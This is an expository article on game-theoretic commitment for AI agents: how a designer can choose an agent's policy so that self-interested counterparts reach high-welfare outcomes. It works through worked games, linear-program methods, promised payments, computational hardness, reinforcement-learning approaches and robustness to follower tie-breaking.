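# Designing an AI agent's policy so that self-interested counterparts reach good outcomes

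## The problem: controlling one player when the rules are fixed

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. One branch, mechanism design, looks for rules (an auction format, a voting procedure, a tax schedule) under which self-interested participants still produce a result that is good by some wider standard. Often, though, nobody involved can set the rules. A company that deploys an AI agent to buy supplies, drive a car or negotiate a contract puts it into an existing market, road network or legal system, among people, firms and programs the company does not control. The company can still choose how its own agent behaves, and its design problem is to do so in a way that leads the others, each responding in their own interest, to a good outcome.

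Brafman and Tennenholtz posed this as a problem for AI in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996). In their example, a designer's warehouse robots obey traffic rules and put tools back where they belong. This works well until another firm sends in a robot built to exploit the others' cooperation. The designer cannot reprogram the newcomer and can only change what the warehouse's own robots do around it. In the same line of work, *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) adds the question of how many agents to control when each one costs money to take over.

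### A good outcome out of reach

A game with two players and two actions each is enough to show the difficulty. The AI agent is the leader and picks U or D. Its counterpart is the follower and picks L or R. Each pair of choices is an outcome, and each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that player. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

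| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

One possible example that fits the numbers is a purchasing agent (the buyer) as leader and a parts supplier as follower. The supplier makes either standard parts (L) or custom parts (R). The buyer either spends its whole budget on parts (U) or spends some of it on tooling for custom parts (D). Custom parts are worth more to the buyer. If the buyer has paid for the tooling, both sides benefit from custom parts. If not, the supplier bears the cost and the buyer keeps the gain. If the buyer pays for tooling but the supplier makes standard parts, the tooling is a waste for both.

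Suppose the two players choose at the same time. Against L, the leader gets 1 from U and 0 from D. Against R, it gets 3 from U and 2 from D. U is better by 1 either way, so it is a dominant action. The follower can work this out, so it expects U and chooses L, which gives it 1 instead of the 0 it would get from R. The outcome is (U, L). Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game to show the advantage of commitment and notes that (U, L) is its only equilibrium.

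The equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Of the four outcomes, only (U, L) qualifies. At (U, R) the follower would gain by switching to L, at (D, R) the leader would gain by switching to U, and at (D, L) either player would gain by switching.

Yet (D, R) gives the leader 2 where (U, L) gives it 1, and the follower gets 1 in both cases. Moving from (U, L) to (D, R) is therefore a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Announcing D is not enough to bring this about. As Conitzer points out, the leader would still gain 1 by playing U instead, whatever the follower does, so the follower disregards the announcement and plays L.

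### Policies and best responses

The leader needs commitment, which means binding itself to a policy that others can observe or infer before they act. In Conitzer's version, the leader cannot back out, and the follower sees what the leader has committed to before moving. If the leader could bind itself to D in this way, the follower would answer with R.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. It can be complicated in a long interaction, but here the leader acts once, so its policy is just a choice between U and D, possibly a random one. A policy that fixes one action is a pure strategy, and one that assigns probabilities to several actions is a mixed strategy. We write p for the leader's policy. Since the probability of D completely describes the policy in this game, we also use p for that probability.

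When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower knows the probabilities but must act before learning which action they produce. If the leader instead tossed a coin to choose what to commit to, got D, and showed the follower the result, the follower would face plain D. Under a mixed commitment, the follower compares expected payoffs, the averages weighted by probability. L gives the follower 1 when the leader plays U and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − p. The expected payoff of R is p.

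A best response is an action or policy that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. The follower's best response is L when p is below one half and R when p is above it. At exactly one half, L, R and every mixture of the two give the follower 0.5, so all of them are best responses. The best response set, written BR(p), contains every best response to a given leader policy. It has a single member at every p except one half.

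### The problem stated formally

Let W be the welfare criterion, the function by which the designer ranks outcomes, and let W(p, b) be its value when the leader follows p and the follower responds with b. The designer chooses p to make W(p, b) as large as possible, knowing that b will lie in BR(p). Where the set has several members this is not yet a complete instruction, since the designer controls p and the follower picks b. There are two usual ways to complete it:

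- Optimistic: maximise over p the *highest* value of W(p, b) among all b in BR(p).
- Cautious: maximise over p the *lowest* value of W(p, b) among all b in BR(p).

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) gives both definitions for a leader that maximises its own payoff, which W replaces here. Its cautious version uses a supremum, the least upper bound, instead of a maximum, because a leader can sometimes get as close as it likes to the best guaranteed value without any policy reaching it. The optimistic solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the cautious one a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

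The gap between the two can be wide. Let W be the sum of the two payoffs and set p to one half. If the follower answers R, the outcome is (U, R) or (D, R), and W is 3 in both cases. If the follower answers L, W is 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The follower is equally well off either way, but the optimistic designer values this policy at 3 and the cautious designer values it at 1.

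The optimistic version assumes that a follower who is indifferent between actions picks the one the leader prefers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) defends this assumption for a single follower, who loses nothing by doing the leader a favour. It rejects the assumption for several followers, because they have to reach an equilibrium among themselves and may all prefer a different one from the one the leader likes best. The cautious version assumes that an indifferent follower picks the action that is worst for the leader, but it still assumes that the follower never gives up any of its own payoff, however small the amount.

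### Rule-makers and selfish leaders

In ordinary mechanism design, the designer chooses the game. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil in one state of the world and gas in another, but only the consumers know which state holds. Asking them doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas in both states and Bob prefers oil in both, so each would report the state that leads to their preferred fuel. Instead, the authority draws up a two-by-two table with a fuel in each cell, and lets Alice pick the row and Bob the column. It arranges the fuels so that the only Nash equilibrium produces oil in the first state and gas in the second. The authority can do this because it sets the outcome in each cell, whereas the designer of a purchasing agent has to work with outcomes that are already fixed.

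An outsider who cannot change the rules but can promise money falls between these cases. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider two agents choosing between a fast service provider, worth 6 to a lone user and 3 to each of two, and a slow one, worth 4 to a lone user and 2 to each of two. An outsider who wants them to split up promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Fast is then dominant for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they split up and the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that, in general, the cost of securing a particular outcome this way is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone, which is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. For (D, R) in the purchasing game, the leader could gain 1 by deviating and the follower nothing, so an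 outsider would have to pay 1. A designer who controls the leader needs no outside money, but the leader gives up the extra 1 it would get by switching to U.

The line between these problems depends partly on how they are described. Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, treat mechanism design as a special kind of leader-follower game in which the leader's move is a set of rules for allocations and payments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give an AI system that kind of move. In their demonstration, players harvest apples and vote on whether the AI should pursue productivity or equality, and the AI sets the tax rates. To the follower, any policy the leader has committed to works like a rule, because it fixes what each available action will bring. The problems differ in how much the leader can vary. In the purchasing game,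 L is worth 1 − p to the follower and R is worth p, so the leader can make one more attractive only by making the other less so, and no policy raises either above 1. A rule-maker with a budget could pay the follower extra for choosing one action, which would raise its value, even above 1, without lowering the other's.

The other closely related idea is the selfish leader in economics. Von Stackelberg's 1934 book, translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011), studied markets between free competition and monopoly, including duopolies, which have two sellers. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If both firms choose quantities at once, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one commits first, it makes 6, the other's best response is 3, and the price drops to 3. The leader then earns 18, a gain of 2, while the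 follower earns 9, a loss of 7. In Zhu and Başar's notation, such a leader picks the x that maximises U_L(x, y*(x)), its own payoff when the follower gives its best response y*(x).

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and conflict, took the idea of commitment well beyond markets. In Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling deliberately set aside the search for mutually profitable adjustments to study situations where more for one side means less for the other. The design problem here is how to use commitment to reach those mutually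 profitable adjustments.

Replacing the leader's payoff with W barely changes the mathematics, so methods built for selfish leaders carry over. A well-meaning leader still needs commitment, however. If the leader's objective is the sum of payoffs and both players move at once, the leader plays U against L, because U yields a sum of 2 and D a sum of 0. The follower plays L against U, so the players are stuck at (U, L) again. (D, R) is now an equilibrium too, but nothing in the game steers the players towards it.

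### Three ways to rank outcomes

Zhang and colleagues list the standard candidates for W. The utilitarian criterion is the sum of payoffs, and the egalitarian criterion is the lowest payoff. Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs and takes a root, which does not affect the ranking. A more general form, common in bargaining theory, multiplies the players' gains over their fallbacks, which are the payoffs they would get if they reached no agreement.

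| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, R) | 2, 1 | 3 (joint first) | 1 (joint first) |
| (U, R) | 3, 0 | 3 (joint first) | 0 (joint last) |
| (U, L) | 1, 1 | 2 (third) | 1 (joint first) |
| (D, L) | 0, 0 | 0 (last) | 0 (joint last) |

Only (D, R) has both the highest total payoff and the highest minimum payoff. (U, R) has the same total, but the supplier gets nothing. The result of simultaneous play has the same minimum payoff as (D, R), but a lower total.

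Adding payoffs also requires the two players' numbers to be on a common scale, which the follower's behaviour doesn't reveal. Multiplying the follower's payoffs by 10 leaves its behaviour unchanged, but the sum at (U, L) becomes 11 while the sum at (U, R) stays at 3, which reverses their order. Brafman and Tennenholtz, who call an outcome efficient when it maximises the sum, warn that adding payoffs across agents is "a dangerous practice". They justify it in their own model because chance decides which agents meet and in which role, so the largest sum also gives every agent its best long-run average. This justification doesn't apply to a buyer and a supplier who never switch roles.

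The product of gains ranks outcomes the same way whatever scale each player's gains are measured on, since multiplying one player's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10. But the ranking depends heavily on the fallback. With a fallback of zero for both players, (D, R) scores 2, (U, L) scores 1 and the rest score 0. With the simultaneous result of 1 each as the fallback, (D, R) scores 0 because the follower gains nothing there, and (D, L) scores 1 because two losses multiply to a positive number. To avoid rewarding shared losses, the criterion applies only to outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback.

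When outcomes are random, the designer must also choose whether to apply the egalitarian criterion to expected or actual payoffs. Suppose a fair coin decides between payoffs of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each player gets 1 on average, but one always ends up with 0. Zhang and colleagues use expected payoffs, so they score the coin flip at 1. A designer who cares about the worst-off player after the flip would score it at 0.

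### What the designer has to get right

Among other things, the formal statement assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), which treats an electricity supplier as leader and a consumer as follower, points out that the leader cannot work out the best response set without the follower's data. If the designer believes the follower gets 1 at (D, R) when the true figure is 0.5, the designer will expect a policy with p at 0.6 to lead the follower to play R. But the follower actually gets 0.4 from L and 0.3 from R, so it plays L. Mechanism designers usually assume less. Maskin's authority did not know what its consumers wanted and built rules that led them to reveal it. A leader that moves first and only once cannot learn the follower's payoffs this way.

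The follower must also know the policy and believe it. If the policy is mixed, the follower must know a probability, which a single observed action does not reveal.

The follower then has to respond well. At p = 0.51, R is worth 0.51 to the follower and L is worth 0.49, so it loses 0.02 if it carelessly chooses L. That mistake reduces the expected sum of payoffs from 3 to 0.98.

Finally, W has to be right, and the optimisation does not check whether it is. In the duopoly, a designer who counts only the two firms would prefer simultaneous play to leadership, because the firms together earn 32 instead of 27. But the outcome also affects the buyers, who are third parties, meaning people affected by the game who are not players in it. Under leadership they get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 units at a price of 4. Their gain, which is what the goods are worth to them less what they pay,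 rises from 32 to 40.5. If W includes the buyers' gain as well as the firms' earnings, leadership is better, with a total of 67.5 instead of 64.

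## Computing the best policy when the follower's payoffs are known

If the designer knows the follower's payoffs, and the follower sees the policy and responds to it without mistakes, the designer can compute the best commitment. With two players and a modest number of actions, the computation is fast.

Conitzer describes the standard method, which Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. The difficulty is that the leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, and the follower's response can jump between one and the next. In the purchasing game it jumps from L to R as p, the probability of D, passes one half. The method deals with this by taking the follower's possible responses one at a time:

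1. Pick one follower action, b.
2. Look only at the leader's mixed strategies to which b is a best response. Among these, find the one with the highest value of the objective when the follower plays b.
3. Do the same for every other follower action. If no mixed strategy makes some action a best response, drop that action.
4. Commit to the strategy with the highest value overall.

Step 2 is a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities p(a) that the leader puts on each of its actions a. Write u(a, b) for the follower's payoff and W(a, b) for the welfare of an outcome. The program for b is:

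- maximise Σₐ p(a) · W(a, b)
- subject to Σₐ p(a) · [u(a, b) − u(a, b′)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action b′
- with Σₐ p(a) = 1 and every p(a) ≥ 0.

The second line is the best-response condition, which requires that the follower not gain on average by switching from b to b′. Conitzer's version has the leader's own payoff in place of W in the first line. Nothing else changes, because the constraints contain only the follower's payoffs.

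The sum of payoffs fits this form directly. To maximise the lowest expected payoff, the designer adds an unknown, t, requires it to be no larger than either player's expected payoff, and maximises it. The product of expected gains isn't linear, but its logarithm is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one and standard convex optimisation can find it.

### The purchasing game solved

The purchasing game needs two programs. In the program for L, the best-response condition is 1 − p ≥ p, so p can be at most one half. Both players get 1 − p, so p = 0 is best by every criterion, which gives the old outcome (U, L) with payoffs of 1 and 1. In the program for R, p must be at least one half. The leader gets 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p and the follower gets p.

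| Objective | Best p if the follower plays R | Payoffs | Value | Best value if the follower plays L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's own payoff | 1/2 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | anything from 1/2 to 1 | from 2.5, 0.5 to 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest payoff | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish buyer pays for tooling only as often as it must to keep the supplier making custom parts. Setting p to exactly one half works only if the supplier breaks a tie in the buyer's favour, but p = 0.51 still gives the buyer 2.49. The two players' payoffs add up to 3 for every p in the range, because changing p only shifts payoff from one player to the other. The lower of the two payoffs is highest at p = 1, where it equals the lower payoff at (U, L). A designer who breaks that tie by comparing the other player's payoff will choose D.

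### Why the calculation is fast

The method solves one linear program for each follower action. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. With ten leader actions and probabilities in steps of one percent, a grid search over mixed strategies would have to check about 4.3 trillion points, and the best policy may still lie between them.

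When players move simultaneously instead, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. As Conitzer notes, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs add up to more than some threshold is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long as the game grows, and most computer scientists expect that to remain so. A designer can therefore find the policy with the highest total welfare under commitment far more easily than the highest total welfare that simultaneous play could produce.

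### A welfare goal is not a commitment

It is tempting to skip all this and simply give the agent the right goal. If the AI agent wants the highest total payoff, why bind it to anything? In the purchasing game, replacing the leader's payoff with the sum gives this table, with the leader's new payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Simultaneous play can still end at (U, L), with a welfare of 2. The other equilibrium, (D, R), is fragile. If the follower plays R, the leader gets 3 from either action, but if there is any chance that the follower plays L, the leader does better with U. A well-meaning leader therefore never gains by choosing D over U, and a supplier who works this out has good reason to expect U and make standard parts.

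Both players may want the better outcome and still miss it, because the agent takes the follower's action as given when it chooses its own. D is valuable only for its effect on the follower's choice, and an agent that decides after the follower, or at the same time, can't influence that choice. A self-driving car that picks its route afresh every morning to minimise everyone's travel time has a similar problem, because it has a welfare goal but no commitment. Once the designer commits the purchasing agent to D, R is the supplier's only best response, and (U, L) is no longer possible.

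So W belongs in the designer's calculation. The agent then needs the resulting policy and a reason to stick to it when U looks harmless. An agent that recalculates what is best for welfare when it acts can undo the commitment even if its values haven't changed.

### Never worse than simultaneous play

Commitment raised welfare in the purchasing game from 2 to 3. If the follower breaks ties in favour of the leader's objective, commitment never does worse than simultaneous play in any game. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) proves this for a selfish leader, and the proof carries over to W.

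If the follower breaks ties in favour of W, the leader's best commitment achieves at least as much welfare as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In any such equilibrium, the leader plays some mixed strategy p. The follower may also mix, but every action it plays with positive probability must be a best response to p. The equilibrium's welfare is the average of W(p, b) over those actions, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one of them gives at least that average. If the leader commits to p, the follower chooses the best response with the highest W, so welfare is at least as high as in the equilibrium, and the best commitment does at least as well as p.

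The step about averages holds for any criterion that averages a score over outcomes, such as the sum of payoffs. It also holds for the lowest expected payoff. The follower gets the same amount from all its best responses, so choosing the one best for the leader can't lower the minimum.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and both find it worthwhile to comply. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader's payoff from commitment is also at least as good as its payoff from any correlated equilibrium. Conitzer explains this by merging the separate linear programs into one, whose constraints are those of a correlated equilibrium without the ones that make the leader willing to comply. Removing constraints never lowers the best achievable value, whatever the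 objective, so the argument also applies to the sum of the two players' payoffs.

The leader must be able to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, each gets 0 on average. A leader who must commit to heads or tails always loses, so its payoff falls from 0 to −1.

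### What selfish leadership does to the follower

The guarantee covers only the leader's objective. In the purchasing game, the selfish buyer raises its own payoff from 1 to 2.5, while the supplier's drops from 1 to 0.5.

That isn't inevitable. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give a game with exactly the same payoffs under selfish commitment and the opposite effect on the follower:

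| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Bottom is dominant for the leader, so simultaneous play ends at (Bottom, Right), where both get 0. If a selfish leader instead commits to an even mixture, the follower plays Left and the payoffs are again 2.5 and 0.5, but this time the follower does better than under simultaneous play.

The two games differ in how much the follower could have secured by itself. Its guaranteed payoff is the highest average payoff it can be sure of whatever the leader does, and a follower who responds well gets at least that much under any commitment. In the purchasing game, the supplier can guarantee 0.5 by mixing L and R evenly, and simultaneous play gives it 1. The selfish buyer's commitment pushes it from 1 down to 0.5. In the second game, both the guarantee and the simultaneous payoff are 0, so the follower has nothing to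 lose. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove the general rule for two-by-two games without special ties. If the leader has a dominated action and gains by mixing it in until the follower is indifferent, the follower ends up worse off than at equilibrium exactly when its equilibrium payoff was above its guarantee. They leave the question open for larger games.

The selfish leader and the welfare-maximising one also differ more in the second game than in the purchasing game. Committing to Top gives each player 2, for a total of 4. The selfish mixture gives the leader 0.5 more and the follower 1.5 less, for a total of 3.

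### How much commitment is worth

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines three measures: the benefit of committing to a single action, the benefit of committing to a mixed strategy, and the ratio between what the two achieve. In the purchasing game, a selfish leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 with a single action and 2.5 with a mixed strategy. The sums of both players' payoffs are 2, 3 and 3, so randomising adds nothing to the total.

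A selfish leader gains nothing by committing to a strategy in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Its best mixed commitment gives it the same payoff as equilibrium play. Leonardos and Melolidakis extend this result to weakly unilaterally competitive games, in which a player who improves its own payoff by changing strategy never improves the other's.

The Traveler's Dilemma is at the other extreme. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. A player who expects the other to name any number above 2 does best by going one lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. A leader who can commit does best by naming 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower then names 99, and both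 get 98⅓ on average.

The selfish solution is also the fairest, because it maximises the worse-off player's payoff. No commitment gives the leader more than 98⅓, so none can give the worse-off player more than that. The solution doesn't quite maximise the sum of the payoffs. If the leader commits to 100, the follower plays 99. The leader then gets 97 and the follower 101, for a total of 198 instead of 196⅔.

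Leonardos and Melolidakis also show that, outside games with special ties, a selfish leader can beat all its equilibrium payoffs only if its best commitment is a mixture. This restriction does not apply to a leader that maximises W. In the purchasing game, the plain action D is enough because a welfare-maximising leader is willing to forgo the extra 1 from U. This helps the designer, since a counterpart can check a fixed action much more easily than a probability.

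### Adding promised payments

Some followers don't respond to the leader's policy. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the last steps of undercutting in the Traveler's Dilemma form a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant for the follower, so it defects whatever the leader has committed to, and the two players' payoffs always total 4.

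This changes if the leader can also commit to paying the follower. Suppose the leader commits to cooperating and promises to pay 1 if the follower cooperates too. The follower then gets 4 whether it cooperates or defects, and any slightly larger payment would make it strictly prefer to cooperate. With a payment of 1, mutual cooperation gives the leader 2 and the follower 4. The total is 6, up from 4 under mutual defection, but the leader is no better off.

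Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to calculate the payment in general. If the leader commits to a single action, it must pay the follower's payoff from its best alternative minus its payoff from the intended action. For mixed strategies, they add the expected payment as a variable in each linear program. A selfish leader subtracts this payment from its objective. If the designer instead maximises the sum of payoffs and both players value money equally, the payments cancel out of the objective and only loosen the best-response condition. With a large enough budget, the leader can induce any outcome in the table, including the one with the highest total payoff.

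They also give a small game in which a selfish leader needs both tools. Here the follower's actions are in the rows, and the leader's payoff still comes first:

| Follower's action | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only at (Bottom, Left). Commitment alone can't produce this outcome, because the follower prefers Right to Left unless the leader always plays Top, which gives the leader −1. Payments alone also fail. Without commitment, the leader would play only Bottom, because Top always gives it −1. The follower would then get 2 from Middle, so the leader would have to pay it 2 to choose Left and would have nothing left over.

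With both tools, the leader plays Top a third of the time and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). The chance of Top lowers the follower's expected payoff from Middle to 2/3, and the promised payment raises its expected payoff from Left to 2/3. Right also yields 2/3, so the follower is indifferent among all three. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays Left, and the leader gets 1/3.

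The follower also does worse here than in simultaneous play, which ends at (Bottom, Middle) with payoffs of 0 for the leader and 2 for the follower. Combining commitment with payments gives the leader 1/3 and the follower 2/3, which halves the total from 2 to 1. Payments widen the range of outcomes a leader can achieve, but the result still depends on the leader's objective.

### Where the calculation becomes hard

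The fast method assumes one follower with known payoffs. Often the designer knows only that the follower is one of several types, each with its own payoffs and probability. For example, a supplier might have spare capacity or be fully booked. If the leader commits to a single action and makes no payments, the problem is still easy. For each action, the designer works out how every type would respond and averages the leader's payoff, weighted by the types' probabilities. With mixed strategies, the natural extension of the method needs a separate linear program for every combination of the types' responses. Ten types with three actions each give 59,049 combinations.

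When the leader can promise payments and the follower may be one of several types, the best commitment is hard to compute even if the leader has only one action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this by turning a known pricing problem into a commitment problem. A shop must set prices for several items, and each customer buys at most one. Lowering the price of one item may attract one kind of customer but draw another away from a more expensive item, so the shop can't set each price separately. A leader who promises payments to a follower of unknown type has the same difficulty.

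With several followers, the leader's commitment creates a game among the followers, which may have more than one equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the followers settle on the equilibrium the leader likes best. They prove that, even under this assumption, finding the best commitment with payments is NP-hard with just two followers.

The problem becomes tractable again if the leader can send private recommendations. The leader draws an action for every player at random, tells each follower only its own action, and chooses the probabilities and payments so that everyone does best by complying. One linear program then finds the optimum for any number of players. Large games are still hard to solve, because the program has a variable for every outcome, and ten players with five actions each have almost ten million outcomes.

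### Learning a policy by reinforcement learning

Most real interactions are larger still. A purchasing agent, for example, negotiates over many steps, sees only part of the situation, and has too many possible policies to list in a table. The usual substitute for an exact solution is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, prove that training a leader against a follower that always responds optimally to the leader's current policy can fail. They construct a game in which two standard learning methods never find the leader's best policy this way. This happens because a good policy may contain a threat, such as answering defection with defection. A follower who foresees the threat never defects, so the leader never practises carrying it out, and it can learn the wrong lesson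 from its occasional experiments.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making the follower's adaptation part of the leader's training. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single agent acting step by step with incomplete information.) Each training episode has two phases. In the first, the follower's learning algorithm repeatedly presents the leader with situations, observes its actions and settles on a response, while the leader earns no reward. In the second, the two play the actual game with the follower's response fixed, and the leader collects its reward.

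The leader must follow the same policy in both phases. If it could tell the phases apart, it could play D while the follower was learning and then break its commitment by playing U when the rewards counted. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the best policy in the two-phase problem is also the best commitment against that particular response algorithm. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy.

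The leader must also learn from the first phase, even though that phase brings no reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that a standard update based only on second-phase actions can, on average, make the policy worse. In the purchasing game, for example, U earns a selfish leader 1 more than D during play, whatever the follower does. A leader that learns only from play therefore shifts towards U and never connects its failure to play D with the supplier's switch to standard parts.

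Training a new follower for every small change in the leader's policy is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead trained one follower in advance against many random leader policies. At the start of each episode, this follower receives the leader's actions in a fixed list of situations and adjusts its play accordingly. On twelve repeated two-action games, their method came close to the theoretical optimum in about 50,000 steps. An earlier method had similar results after 1.28 billion steps, though it may have reached them sooner.

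They then tried a version of *Space Invaders* in which one player receives bullets and can sell them to the other. The buyer earns ten times as much per alien hit, so selling every bullet gives the highest combined earnings. When the seller led, it learned to charge almost as much as a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to refuse prices much above what a bullet was worth to the seller. In both cases the leader took nearly all the gains from trade, as the theory of selfish commitment predicts.

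Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained leaders with a welfare objective. In one experiment, the leader offers a single item to two buyers and chooses the order and prices of its offers, much like a rule-maker. Welfare is the value of the item to whoever gets it. Without communication, the best possible sequence of offers reaches an expected welfare of 0.380. When each buyer could first send one of two messages, the leader learned in all 25 training runs to reach 0.440, the maximum possible even with full knowledge of the buyers' values. Results were weaker when each buyer had more possible values. With six values, no run reached the maximum, but the average of each run's best result still beat the best policy without messages.

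A second experiment is closer to the designer's usual position. An online platform decides which of two sellers to show to consumers after seeing their prices but without knowing their costs. The sellers use their own learning algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high. The platform wants to maximise consumer surplus, the value consumers get from the products shown minus what they pay. Its learned rules achieved an average consumer surplus of 0.697, 8.4% more than the best fixed price cap.

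Results varied widely across the 25 training runs, with 20 beating the cap and five falling short of it. A simple hand-designed rule, which shows only the cheaper seller when prices differ within a middle range, scored 0.736. This beat the average of the learned rules but not the best of them, which scored 0.755. The top learned rule agreed with the hand-designed rule whenever the sellers' prices were equal but treated many unequal pairs differently, which steered the sellers' learning more reliably towards low prices. That advantage comes from fitting the rule to one learning algorithm, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether it would hold against sellers that learn differently.

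## Allowing for indifferent and imperfect followers

A policy tailored to one expected response can do badly if the actual response differs slightly. At p = 1/2 in the purchasing game, the supplier is indifferent between making standard parts (L) and custom parts (R), but the expected sum of payoffs falls from 3 to 1 if it chooses L instead of R. The designer therefore has to consider every best response, not only the one assumed in the linear program.

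### Ties and the small adjustment

Every finite game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, but it may not have a weak one, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader. For example, the selfish buyer wants the lowest p that still produces R. At exactly 1/2, it gets 2.5 if the tie goes its way and 0.5 if it doesn't. At any slightly higher p, it is sure of slightly less than 2.5. It can always gain a little by moving p closer to 1/2 without reaching it, so there is no best policy if ties go against the buyer.

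This hardly matters in money terms, since p = 0.5001 gives the buyer 2.4999 however the supplier breaks ties. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader can get arbitrarily close to its optimistic value even under pessimistic tie-breaking in generic games, meaning all games except those with special coincidences among the payoffs. Leonardos and Melolidakis sketch the reason, which is that the leader can give up a tiny amount of payoff to move to a nearby policy where the response it wants is the follower's only best response.

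The adjustment fails if no nearby policy has that property. For instance, if L and R always paid the supplier the same, no value of p would make R strictly better. Bulinski and colleagues point to security games in which limits on what the defender can do rule out the adjustment. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions also no longer hold with three or more players.

### Pure or unstable

The small adjustment protects the leader's payoff against ties, but the resulting policy is still fragile. Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader then has a single optimal commitment, and if it is mixed, it is unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a pure optimal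 commitment is stable.

The proof divides the leader's policies into regions, one for each follower action, where that action is a best response. Within a region, the leader's payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities in its policy, so it is highest at a corner. A corner that isn't a pure strategy lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent. The tie is harmless only if both responses give the leader the same payoff. In an example from Bulinski and colleagues, the follower has the same payoffs as the supplier and is indifferent at p = 1/2. This tie is harmless only if the leader's two payoffs under L add up to the same total as its two payoffs under R. For the selfish buyer, those totals are 1 and 5, so the tie is not harmless.

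The 2026 theorem is about the policy at the optimum, so it doesn't contradict von Stengel and Zamir's theorem, which is about the value a leader can approach. At p = 0.5001, the buyer's payoff of 2.4999 doesn't depend on how the supplier breaks ties, but if the supplier chose L, it would lose only 0.0002 and the buyer would lose 2.

The theorem also covers a leader that maximises the sum of payoffs, since adding the follower's fixed payoffs to randomly drawn ones leaves the distribution continuous. The purchasing game is an exception, because every p from 1/2 to 1 gives a sum of 3. The exception disappears if the buyer's payoff at (D, R) changes slightly from 2. At 1.99, the only optimum would be the unstable p = 1/2, and at 2.01 it would be D.

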